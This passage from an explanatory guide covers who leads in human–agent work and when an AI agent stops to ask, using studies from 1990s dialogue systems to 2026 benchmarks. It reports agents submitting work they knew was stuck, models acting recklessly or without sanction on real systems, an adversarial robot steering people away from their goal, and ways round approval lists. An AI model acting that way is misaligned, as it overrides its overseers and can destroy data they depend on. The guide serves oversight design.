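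The 1988 rules have no type for editing a document. The closest is a command, because the person changes a step to change what the agent does. If an edit counts as a command, a person who deletes the line about the billing table takes control. Another person with the same screen and authority who reads the list and presses "Accept" is answering a question, which leaves control with the agent.

When people can rewrite a plan, they tend to give orders. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 13 people at an industrial research lab to repair plans for a group of agents. They could edit a diagram of the plan or describe changes in text. Of their 178 text messages, 169 specified what to do, as in "split this node", and only nine described a fault and left the remedy to the agents' planner. Ten of the 13 preferred to inspect and correct the plan before running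 any of it. The results show that an editable plan lets people do more than answer yes or no. They do not show how often a busy overseer would edit a plan that looked fine, because the participants were told to fix plans that could contain errors.

How a person makes the change matters too. In He and colleagues' system, a direct edit applies exactly as the person made it, whereas a text message goes to a language model that writes a new version. Participants saw feedback on the whole plan as easy but risky, and one compared it to rolling dice. A person who writes "leave billing alone" takes the lead in the conversation just as firmly as one who deletes the billing table's line, but has to read the new plan to find out whether the agent understood.

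Accepting a plan can also permit more than the steps it contains. When a plan is ready in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the person can normally approve it and let the agent work under automatic checks, approve it and review each edit by hand, or keep planning and explain what to change. They can also rewrite the plan in a text editor before choosing. Both kinds of approval are answers and leave control with the agent, but the first gives it much more freedom. Asking for changes is an instruction, so it gives control to the person.

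Individual tool calls allow a similar range of replies. Anthropic's guide for developers describes how a person can approve or reject a call, change its inputs before it runs, block it and suggest an alternative, or send a new instruction instead. The last three are in effect commands, and each gives the person control. The person can also approve a call and have the decision remembered, so that matching calls run without a prompt. In the conversation this is still an answer, but it extends the agent's permission to actions the person has not yet seen.

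### Control after common agent events

The 1988 rules apply only to utterances, but an agent may make dozens of tool calls between messages. The sensible way to extend the rules is to leave control where it was during those calls and record separately what the calls changed.

An agent often works for some time after receiving an order and then asks permission in its first message. It makes more sense to treat this request as the agent's own question, which gives the agent control, because the agent chose what to propose and when to ask. Read literally, the rules would leave control with the person because the question follows a command. But that exception exists because such questions usually clarify the order, and "May I delete these 14 tables?" does not.

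A person can interrupt Claude Code in two ways. According to Anthropic, pressing Escape cancels the running tool call, and the agent then waits for instructions unless the person already has a message in the queue. If the person types a correction without stopping the agent, the message stays in the queue until the running calls have finished. Both interruptions are commands under the 1988 rules, but a deletion already under way could finish before the agent reads a typed correction.

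The table below assigns control using the rules, these extensions, and Strayer and Heeman's interpretation of answers. The assignments are illustrative and do not come from a study. The last column shows what the software should do with the action.

| Event | Closest type | Who should hold control | What should happen to the action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The person gives the agent a task | Command | Person | Nothing is pending yet |
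| The agent asks what the task means | Question after a command | Person | The agent waits |
| The person explains | Answer | Person | The agent can begin work |
| The agent reports a finding that nobody asked for | Assertion | Agent | No change |
| The agent makes a tool call without writing a message | None | No change | The call runs if the agent has permission |
| The agent asks to carry out an action | Question | Agent | The action waits |
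| The person approves the action | Answer | Agent | The action runs |
| The person refuses and adds nothing | Answer | Agent | The software blocks the action |
| The person replies with a question | Question after a question | Agent | The action waits until the person decides |
| The person refuses and gives another instruction | Command | Person | The software blocks the action |
| The person changes a tool call and approves it | Command | Person | The changed call runs |
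| The person rewrites the plan | Command | Person | The plan waits until the person accepts it |
| The person accepts the plan | Answer | Agent | The agent starts the steps it has permission for |
| The person presses stop | Command | Person | The software cancels the running call |
| The person types a correction while the agent works | Command | Person, once the agent has read it | Running calls may finish first |
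| The agent sums up the finished work | Summary | Agent, until the person takes up the offer | Nothing is pending |

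## Set how much the AI leads and when that may change

Control of a conversation can pass between a person and an agent several times in a minute, but a designer also has to decide how much of the work the agent should lead overall. That share can stay fixed for a whole task or change along the way. A fixed share is easier to predict and check. A changing share can suit a person both as a beginner and after a month of experience, but someone has to decide what causes a change and who may make it.

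### Four modes for repairing a circuit

Around 1990, researchers at Duke University built the Circuit Fix-It Shop, a system that talked people through repairing a simple electronic circuit. In *A Dialog Control Algorithm and Its Performance*, Smith, Hipp and Biermann (1992) reasoned that the user would sometimes be better than the machine at part of the problem, and that the machine should then let the user lead.

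*Effects of Variable Initiative on Linguistic Behavior* (Smith and Gordon, 1997) illustrates the system's four modes with a user who says "the light is off" when the computer knows that the light comes on only if the switch is up.

| Mode | Who leads | What the computer does next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directive | The computer, completely | Ignores the remark and works on getting the switch up |
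| Suggestive | The computer, but the user can move to closely related matters | Turns to the position of the switch when the light is off |
| Declarative | The user, but the computer can volunteer relevant facts | Tells the user that the light is on when the switch is up |
| Passive | The user, completely | Acknowledges the remark |

The mode stayed fixed during each session. Smith and Gordon explain that they first had to show that the mode affected how people behaved, which would have been hard if it kept changing.

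In all four modes of the Circuit Fix-It Shop, the person did the repair. The computer could tell them to move a wire, but the circuit didn't change unless they moved it. An agent with access to a database can both lead the work and carry it out, so giving it the lead removes that check.

### How people behaved when the computer led less

Smith and Gordon analysed an experiment with eight undergraduates who had some programming experience but were not studying electrical engineering. Each practised in directive mode in the first of three sessions, then attempted up to ten repairs in each of the other two, one in directive mode and one in declarative mode. Half of them used directive mode in the second session and declarative mode in the third, and the rest did the reverse. Together they attempted 141 repairs and completed 118.

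Completed repairs averaged 4.5 minutes in declarative mode and 8.5 minutes in directive mode, and users spoke an average of 10.7 and 27.6 times, respectively. Most of the difference came from testing the circuit, which people soon learned to do without discussion. In one declarative conversation, the user set the controls unprompted, reported a missing wire, added it, and next spoke to say that the circuit was working. The conversation took seven utterances, compared with 35 in a directive conversation about the same fault.

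But users completed 80% of the repairs they attempted in declarative mode, compared with 88% in directive mode. They spoke in longer sentences when they had the lead, and the computer misunderstood 24.7% of what they said, compared with 15.0% in directive mode. The experimenter also had to step in about three times as often. The average times leave out failed repairs, so they make declarative mode look somewhat better than it was.

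The most useful result for oversight is that users tried to correct the computer less often in directive mode than in declarative mode. When the experimenter told them that the computer had misunderstood them, they tried to correct it 24% of the time in directive mode and 52% in declarative mode. Smith and Gordon had expected people to give up on a machine that continued with its own reasoning whatever they said. An overseer whose objections have no effect may also stop making them, and the log would then contain fewer objections even though the agent had not improved.

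Smith and Gordon also applied Whittaker and Stenton's control rules, except that a statement continuing the current topic left control where it was. The computer controlled 97.6% of utterances in directive mode and still controlled 85.7% in declarative mode, when the user was supposed to be leading the task. The modes differed more clearly in how often control shifted, with a shift every 15.8 utterances in directive mode and every 3.3 in declarative mode. Smith and Gordon suggested that frequent shifts might show when a user was ready to take more of the lead, but did not test this.

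The technology limits how far these numbers apply today. Users had a vocabulary of 125 words, had to begin each utterance with "verbie" and end it with "over", and often waited five to ten seconds for a reply. Smith and Gordon advised caution because there were only eight subjects. They suspected that a system should be able to change the mode during a conversation, not only between conversations.

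### Give the lead to whoever is more likely to succeed

In *Mechanisms for Mixed-Initiative Human-Computer Collaborative Discourse*, Guinn (1996) proposed assigning the lead separately for each goal, so a computer could lead the repair of a circuit while the user led the search for the switch. In his scheme, asking someone to achieve a goal gives them the lead over it and its subgoals. Once they have achieved it, the lead returns to whoever had it for the larger goal.

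To decide who should lead, an agent compares its own chance of solving the goal with its partner's. Guinn tested this with a murder mystery in which two computer programs shared the evidence about 22 suspects. Each program ranked the suspects by how likely they were to be guilty. For features that the program knows a suspect has, such as a motive, the formula is

p = 1 − ∏(1 − wᵢ / (k × xᵢ))

Here k is the number of suspects, wᵢ is the proportion of murderers who have feature i, and xᵢ is the proportion of all suspects who have it. The symbol ∏ means to multiply the terms for all the features. Suppose that every murderer has a motive and had access to the poison, while half of the 22 suspects have a motive and a quarter had access. Motive then contributes 1 ÷ (22 × 0.5), or 0.091, and access contributes 1 ÷ (22 × 0.25), or 0.182. A suspect with both scores 1 − (0.909 × 0.818), which is about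 0.26. If the program has no information on whether a suspect has a feature, the formula gives that feature less weight.

The program can't see its partner's evidence, so it estimates the partner's best score from a rough model of what the partner knows. Whoever has the more promising suspect takes the lead. If that suspect turns out to be innocent, the program compares the leader's second choice with the partner's first to decide who leads next.

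Guinn ran 5,008 simulated investigations and compared this rule with choosing a leader at random whenever the two programs disagreed. The rule cut the average time from 82.4 to 44.5 seconds, the number of utterances from 39.9 to 26.7, and the number of suspects examined from 6.2 to 3.4. In a separate mathematical analysis, the rule was 15–20% more efficient than keeping the more knowledgeable program in charge throughout, which is evidence for letting the lead change.

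In one investigation, two programs each claimed the lead, Watson to pursue Suspect 9 and Holmes to pursue Suspect 7. Each justified its claim by listing what it had proved. Holmes listed three facts about Suspect 7, which allowed Watson to complete the proof that Suspect 7 was the murderer. An AI agent could likewise be required to justify deleting a database table by listing what it has established.

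The simulations involved no people, and Guinn acknowledged that the rule needs a good model of what the user knows. He suggested basing the initial model on the user's rank, experience or training record, but thought the model would be hard to update while the user worked.

### Change the lead when a conversation goes wrong

*MIMIC* (Chu-Carroll, 2000), a telephone service for film times, looks for cues in what the caller has just said and adds them to the evidence from earlier turns. It uses Chu-Carroll and Brown's earlier distinction between task and dialogue initiative.

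In a recorded call, a caller asks MIMIC when *Analyze This* is playing in Montclair, which has two cinemas. MIMIC asks which theater the caller wants, and the caller answers "Montclair". That answer is ambiguous and adds nothing new, so MIMIC takes the task initiative by naming the two cinemas and asking the caller to choose. Later, the caller answers a narrow prompt with a complete question. MIMIC treats this as a sign that the caller wants to lead, and then asks an open question: "Can I help you with anything else?"

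MIMIC combines the cues using the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence, which allows some of the evidence to remain undecided between the two parties. The rule multiplies the old and new evidence, discards contradictory combinations, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. In an illustrative case, the evidence starts at 0.5 for the caller leading and 0.5 undecided, and each cue gives 0.4 to the system and leaves 0.6 undecided. After one cue, the caller is still ahead by 0.375 to 0.25. After a second, the system is ahead by 0.47 to 0.26, so it takes two confused answers to change who leads.

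*Evaluating Automatic Dialogue Strategy Adaptation for a Spoken Dialogue System* (Chu-Carroll and Nickerson, 2000) compared MIMIC with two versions that did not adapt, one that always had the task initiative and one that never did. Eight people took part in each comparison, making 112 calls in all. Compared with the version that always led, MIMIC reduced the average number of user turns from 13.6 to 10.3 and the average time from 278 to 230 seconds. Compared with the version that never led, it reduced turns from 14.3 to 10.3 and time from 246 to 201 seconds. Users were also more satisfied with MIMIC in both comparisons, although nearly everyone completed the tasks with every version.

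*Effects of dialog initiative and multi-modal presentation strategies* (Narayanan, Di Fabbrizio and colleagues, 2000) compared system-led, mixed and user-led versions of a staff directory and found no significant difference in user satisfaction, ease of use or whether people thought they had completed the task. MIMIC's advantage may therefore depend on changing who leads at the right moment. MIMIC's testers were also mostly technical people from or connected to Bell Labs.

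MIMIC also tended to lead more in calls where its speech recognition was worse. This was sensible for a film service, because leading meant offering a list of cinemas, which callers could ignore. It would be dangerous for an agent to take more control of a database because it had trouble understanding its instructions. A confused agent could safely offer a list of choices, as MIMIC did, but it should be allowed to do less without asking.

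### Choose a level of autonomy

Designers of current agents often choose an autonomy level from a scale. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They describe five levels, each named after the user's role. The last column of the table below applies these levels to the hypothetical database case.

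| Level | The user's role | The 14 tables |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | The person decides what to check, and the agent runs the searches |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and work, and can take over | The agent drafts the list, and the person edits it and checks some tables |
| 3. Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | The agent asks which departments use old data and revises its own list |
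| 4. Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck or needs permission for a risky action | The agent archives tables by itself but asks before deleting any |
| 5. Observer | Watches while the agent makes all the decisions | The agent deletes the tables, and the person reads the log |

Feng and colleagues argue that developers should choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately instead of raising it whenever the model improves. A very capable agent can still consult its user before every action. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day unsupervised. A database agent with no tool for deleting could work at level 5 without endangering the billing table.

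*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. The level names need care because "consultant" can refer to either the user or the AI. At level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the agent leads. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) places this scale beside another in which the AI is the consultant and acts only when a person calls on it.

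A single level also combines choices a designer may want to make separately. At level 3, the user can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over the work or edit its output directly. At level 4, the user is less involved overall but may have a firm veto over deletions. The billing table could therefore be safer at level 4 than at level 3, so a higher level isn't always riskier for a particular action. Setting a level for each kind of action is better, much as Guinn set the lead for each goal.

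### How users change the arrangement themselves

The level the developer chooses may not last, because people change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that used the company's models through its public API.

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share rose to over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for those with around 10 sessions. A turn in this study runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.

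Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. This is plausible because someone who checks every action beforehand has less need to interrupt. However, one figure counts sessions and the other counts turns across all sessions, so they don't show that the people who approve everything automatically are also the ones watching. An uninterrupted turn also doesn't show whether the person was satisfied or wasn't watching.

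The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Because the rise was steady across model releases, Anthropic thinks that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it, along with better models.

The researchers also used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions by people and 500,000 turns that Claude had ended itself. These were the most common reasons:

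| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
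| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they wanted | 5% |

Only about a third of the interruptions supplied context or corrected Claude, and at least 14% came from people who wanted to continue by themselves. An interruption therefore doesn't always mean that an overseer caught a mistake. Few of Claude's stops were to request approval. It much more often needed a choice or information from the person.

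Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. On the programming interface, people were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. Both figures are upper estimates, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

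The study has several limits:

- It covers one company's models, and the Claude Code results overwhelmingly concern software, which people can test before releasing. Supervisors may find it harder to step back in medicine or law.
- Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may just be people changing a setting they dislike.
- Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.
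- Claude made the classifications, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying conversations by hand.
- The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, so they describe older models than those people use now.

People who disliked the product may also have left before reaching 750 sessions, which would make the experienced group more trusting than users in general.

Anthropic concludes that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The study is weak evidence for this because it did not measure whether approvals or interruptions prevented harm, and because Anthropic sells the agent it studied. It is much better evidence that designers shouldn't expect users to keep their initial settings.

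### Letting either side take over

Two sets of experiments show in more detail what happens when control changes during a task. In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) had eight members of a chess club play with an AI partner. On each turn, the player could choose the type of piece and let the AI choose its move, or let the AI choose the type of piece and make the move themselves. The researchers analysed 381 of these choices, 133 of which were switches from the previous turn.

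Before playing, the eight participants said which role they preferred, but only three then behaved accordingly. A designer who asks users how much control they want should therefore also check what they do. Moves after a switch were slightly worse, losing an average of 0.43 of a pawn in value instead of 0.33. But players tended to switch in more critical positions, so the difficulty of those positions may explain the worse moves.

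Nargund and colleagues then tried to predict role switches from players' gaze, their facial expressions and the state of the game. Their model was right 64.7% of the time. Players had kept the same role in about 65% of their choices, so always guessing "no switch" might have done about as well. These predictions are too unreliable to justify an agent taking control.

In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that stepped in when it expected a person to make a mistake. Participants steered a simulated robot across a frozen lake with hidden slippery squares, which neither they nor the robot could identify perfectly. The robot could block a move or replace it with its own, with or without an explanation. The participant could then accept or oppose the intervention.

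In the first study, with 30 participants, every kind of intervention improved the score, and scores were highest when the robot took control. But most participants disliked it most when the robot took control without explanation, and preferred it to block the move and explain why. The explanations did not significantly improve the score. The researchers suspected that the game was too simple for people to need them.

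The second study, with 28 new participants, tested a robot that learned how willing each person was to comply and adjusted when and how it intervened. It scored better than a robot with fixed rules, and 68% of the participants whose data the researchers analysed liked it best. The researchers also built an adversarial version that used the same method to lower the score, and it kept people from the goal. So an agent that can predict when people will give way can use those predictions to help or hinder them, depending on its objective. Participants played only two short rounds with each robot, which gave them little time to learn when to resist.

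### Who would do better and who is responsible

The competence rule works well for parts of the database job. The agent can search the logs much faster than a person, so it should lead the search. The head of billing probably knows better than the agent whether the company still needs its old invoices, so they should lead on that question.

The rule is less suitable for deciding on the deletions because it compares only the chances of success. Pursuing the wrong suspect in Guinn's murder mystery wasted some time, but deleting the wrong table may destroy records permanently. A designer could account for this difference by multiplying each party's chance of error by the damage the error would do.

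That still wouldn't settle who has the right to decide. Suppose the agent judges 99% of tables correctly and the head of billing judges 97% correctly. Over 14 tables, the agent would average 0.14 mistakes and the head of billing 0.42, so the rule favours the agent. But if the billing table disappears, the head of billing has to explain this to the company and its customers. A contractor who knew the database better than anyone would still need permission to delete the company's records, and so would the agent, however accurate it was.

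If the agent estimates its own competence, the same misunderstanding that makes it think the billing table is unused may also make it confident that it is right. Test results or past decisions that people have checked would be a better basis for the estimate, provided they come from similar work.

Mirsky and colleagues noted the opposite objection, that handing someone a decision achieves nothing if they can't judge it. A head of billing who knows nothing about database logs may approve whatever the agent proposes. But the agent can share what it knows without making the decision, as Holmes did when it listed the evidence against Suspect 7.

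A reasonable rule would therefore treat increases and decreases in how much the agent leads differently. The agent could lead less at any time by asking a question or stopping. Only a person with authority over the action could let it lead more, for a named kind of action, and they could reverse this later. If the agent saw the person about to make a mistake, it could pause the command and explain the problem, but it would give way if they insisted. The fixed-rule robot on the frozen lake also gave way when a user kept choosing the same move.

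This would sometimes waste the agent's abilities. An agent that had archived hundreds of tables without a mistake might be ready to delete some by itself, but it would still have to wait for permission.

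## Choose what makes the agent stop and ask

An agent that needs permission must recognise when to ask for it. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code stopped for many reasons, most often to offer a choice of approaches, and a developer writing a handoff rule has to decide which reasons should count. The developer can base the rule on what makes people interrupt each other, weigh the burden of asking against the harm a mistake could do, or list the actions that always need a person.

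### Problems that make people interrupt

Whittaker and Stenton suggested two principles to explain the 20 interruptions in the support calls they studied. Both parties must believe that the expert's information is true and sufficient to solve the problem, and that the expert's plan is adequate and clear. A party who stops believing either of these should interrupt. Walker and Whittaker later extended the principles to any speaker and listener, and labelled the rules truth, ambiguity and effectiveness.

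An agent often works without any dialogue, so it has to apply these rules to its instructions and its plan instead. The versions below are illustrative.

| What makes a person interrupt | When the agent should stop | The database case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The speaker believes something false | The request depends on something the agent has found to be false | The person says that billing moved to another system, but a job still reads the old table |
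| The speaker lacks a relevant fact | The agent finds something that could change the decision | One of the 14 tables belongs to the finance department |
| A statement is ambiguous | An instruction has several meanings that lead to different actions | "Unused" could mean for three months or for a year |
| Something blocks the plan | A step can't work as the agent described it | The backup that the plan relies on has failed |
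| Part of the plan is already complete | Someone has already done some of the work | A colleague removed three of the tables last week |
| The plan is unclear | The person's reply doesn't settle which steps they accept | The agent offers to archive or delete, and the person types "OK" |

The rule about completed work is easy to leave out. If the colleague also created a new table under one of the old names, an agent working from last week's list would delete the new one.

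These rules cover the reasons for stopping well, but Whittaker and Stenton inferred them from past interruptions and did not test them on new conversations. The rules also leave out the delay a needless interruption causes. On the telephone it wastes a few seconds, but a needless question from an agent can hold up a job until someone reads it.

A more serious problem is that every rule depends on the agent detecting a reason to stop and ask. An agent that has mistaken the billing table for an unused one detects no problem with its plan.

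### Weigh a question against a mistake

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz proposed deciding by expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. He demonstrated this with LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a user had open and estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule something. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

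Leaving aside the option to ask, there are four outcomes, because the program can act or not, and the user can want the action or not. Let p be the probability that the person wants the action. Suppose that a right choice is worth 1, failing to do something the person wanted is worth 0, and doing something they didn't want is worth w. The expected values are

acting = p + (1 − p) × w

leaving alone = 1 − p

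These are equal when p = (1 − w) ÷ (2 − w), and acting is better when p is higher. A wrong edit that someone can easily reverse might be worth 0, which gives a threshold of 0.5. If a wrong deletion is worth −99, the threshold is about 0.990.

Now suppose the agent can ask, and asking is worth 0.9 whatever the answer, because the person gets the right result but loses a little time. Acting is better than asking when p + (1 − p) × w is more than 0.9, which means p must be above (0.9 − w) ÷ (1 − w). Asking is better than leaving alone when 1 − p is less than 0.9, which means p must be above 0.1.

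| | Reversible edit (a mistake is worth 0) | Permanent deletion (a mistake is worth −99) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act, if asking is impossible | Above 0.5 | Above 0.990 |
| Leave alone, if asking is possible | Below 0.1 | Below 0.1 |
| Ask | From 0.1 to 0.9 | From 0.1 to 0.999 |
| Act, if asking is possible | Above 0.9 | Above 0.999 |

The values here are illustrative. Horvitz scales utilities from 0 to 1, but converting these values to that range would not change the thresholds.

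Suppose the agent is 99.5% sure that the person would want a table deleted. If it can easily restore the table, acting is worth 0.995 and it should go ahead. If the deletion is permanent, acting is worth 0.995 − (0.005 × 99), or 0.5, so it should ask. If it couldn't ask, it should delete the table even then, because 99.5% is above the 99.0% threshold. The option to ask makes acting harder to justify because the agent can be careful without leaving the job undone.

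The values can change with the circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, and that failing to take a wanted one is worse when the user is in a hurry. LookOut's users could set the utilities or just the two thresholds.

A designer can also change the values by changing the action. If the agent makes a backup and checks that it works, it can reverse a wrong deletion, and the threshold for acting falls from 0.999 towards 0.9. Another of Horvitz's principles is that an unsure program should do less, but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't tell which day an email meant, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user continue. Similarly, an agent that is unsure whether to delete a table could archive it instead.

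The weak point is the probability p. Horvitz trained LookOut's classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, to answer one narrow question. A database agent would have to distinguish a confidence of 0.990 from one of 0.999, which is the difference between ten mistakes per 1,000 deletions and one. Someone would have to check thousands of similar decisions before trusting those figures. The probability also has to cover both whether the person wants unused tables deleted and whether this table is really unused. An agent could be right to be sure of the first and still be wrong that the billing table is unused.

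A designer can use past results for similar work instead of relying on the agent's confidence. In *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, Gu (2026) sorts requests into 30 types and calculates how often people comparing two models' answers judged them a tie for each type. If a request's type has a tie rate above a set threshold, the system takes extra care, for example by asking a clarifying question or having a second model check the work.

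Gu's number has the advantage of coming from outside the agent, but a tie can also mean that both answers were equally good. Gu showed that task types help predict which model people will prefer, but did not show that asking above the threshold prevents mistakes. A tie rate for "database maintenance" would also be the same for all 14 tables, so it could not distinguish the one that matters from the rest.

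### Actions that always need a person

A fixed list doesn't require estimating probabilities. The obvious criteria are whether someone can reverse the action and how far its effects reach. An email to a customer is worse than an untidy draft because the sender can't take it back and someone outside the company will read it.

Some evidence suggests that users want an agent to ask in the same cases. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can send messages and work with files. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. Emailing a professor had the highest average, 4.65, and was also the task where they trusted the agent least. They trusted the agent more, and wanted it to ask less, on a task with higher stakes, which was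 finding the right version of a final assignment and checking that nothing was missing.

Some students also regretted letting the agent act without a preview even when they rated the result a success, which Pochampally and colleagues call delegation regret. Their study was small and combined irreversibility with an outside reader in a single email task, so it can't show which mattered more. It also measured what people want to approve, not whether their approval prevents harm.

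A list for the database agent might look like this:

| Action | Can someone reverse it? | How far does it reach? | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the usage logs | Nothing changes | The agent's own work | Go ahead |
| Archive a table that no job has read for 90 days | Yes | Possibly other departments | Go ahead and record it |
| Delete a table permanently | Only from a backup | Anyone who needs the data | Ask, naming the table |
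| Tell customers that old invoices are gone | No | People outside the company | Ask, showing the message |
| Delete a backup | No | Every table it covers | Ask |
| Change the agent's own permissions | Usually | Everything it does afterwards | Ask |

Deleting a backup makes later mistakes permanent, even though it may look like tidying. Changing permissions is usually easy to reverse, but the agent may use the new permissions to do something hard to reverse before anyone changes them back.

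A list of actions that need approval can fail if it names commands instead of effects. If the agent needs permission to delete a table but not to empty one, it can destroy the same data without asking. It could also archive a table to a folder that the company clears every week. Any unlisted action that changes something should therefore need a person's approval until somebody classifies it.

A list also treats all deletions alike, so the agent asks about the 13 useless tables as well as the billing table. Nor does it prevent misunderstandings: an agent that misread "unused" could archive 40 wrong tables without breaking a rule. Only a question about the instruction would prevent that, so the agent needs its own judgement about when to ask as well as the list.

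### How well agents judge when to ask

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested that judgement on 300 tasks, half software engineering and half database queries. Each task had three to five gaps that the agent could fill only by asking. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% were missing information, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions, much like the problems that make people interrupt. One task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick".

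A language model played the person and answered only questions that targeted one of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues report recall, the share of gaps the agent asked about, and precision, the share of its questions that targeted a gap. The table below subtracts each from 100% to show the share of gaps missed and the share of questions that were needless. An agent passed a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeded.

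| Model and type of task | Missed gaps | Needless questions | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 44.7% | 86.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 77.3% | 45.7% | 86.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 40.8% | 64.4% | 88.7% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 38.8% | 45.7% | 90.7% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 76.5% | 43.5% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
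| GPT-5.4, software | 73.0% | 47.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 63.8% | 52.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 65.4% | 73.7% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The GPT models mostly carried on with wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 was better at noticing trouble, but in 45% of what the researchers classed as its alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. An instruction to "ask when unsure" would not fix this, because the model was already unsure.

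Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.67 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.33, compared with 38.33 for Claude Opus 4.6. These scores appear to be the percentages of tasks passed. An agent can hardly ever pass a task without filling every gap, so the leading models must now be asking most of the questions they need to. But the pass rate doesn't measure how many needless questions they also ask.

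The benchmark's main score for asking, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores 14.5%. This stops an agent from doing well by asking about everything, but it gives missed gaps and needless questions equal weight. With the values used above for a permanent deletion, a needless question loses 0.1, while making a wrong deletion instead of asking loses 99.9, about a thousand times as much. Someone choosing a model for the database job should therefore look at missed gaps first.

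Every HiL-Bench task contains gaps, so none tests whether an agent recognises when it has nothing to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) uses 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones, and any question on a complete task counts against the agent's precision. *CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to ask when it is worthwhile. Its agent asked questions on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions, vague and clear. Methods that asked about equally often differed substantially in how often they made the right decision, so the number of questions alone is a poor measure.

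An agent can ask fewer questions without doing worse work. In the 2026 study *Asking What Matters*, a model trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5's results on software tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions rose.

When the agent asks also matters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from a task and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the work. On one set of tasks, agents had a success score of 0.78 if they learned the missing goal after 10% of the work, 0.50 if they learned it after 30%, and 0.40 if they never learned it. By 70%, learning the goal no longer helped. Information about which data to use helped less when supplied early, but still helped slightly halfway through.

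The models didn't ask early enough on their own. In 300 sessions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through. All three models date from late 2025, so current ones may time their questions better.

Agents can't ask everything at the start, though. Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 61% of the gaps in a database task when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could just read the task. The database agent should ask what "unused" means before it searches, since everything else depends on the answer. It can't ask about the nightly billing job until it has found that job, so it should finish searching before it deletes anything.

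### Tell the agent or have software enforce the rule

The agent's own judgement can't be the only trigger, as cybersecurity tests in 2026 showed. Anthropic reported in September that Claude models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were affecting real systems, and acted recklessly to complete their tasks. In October, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an investigation into a model that took unsanctioned action during a test.

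An agent that mistakes the live database for a test copy has no reason to ask before deleting anything. A rule in its instructions may not help, because the agent decides whether the rule applies. If software blocks the deletion until a person approves it, the safeguard works even when the agent is mistaken.

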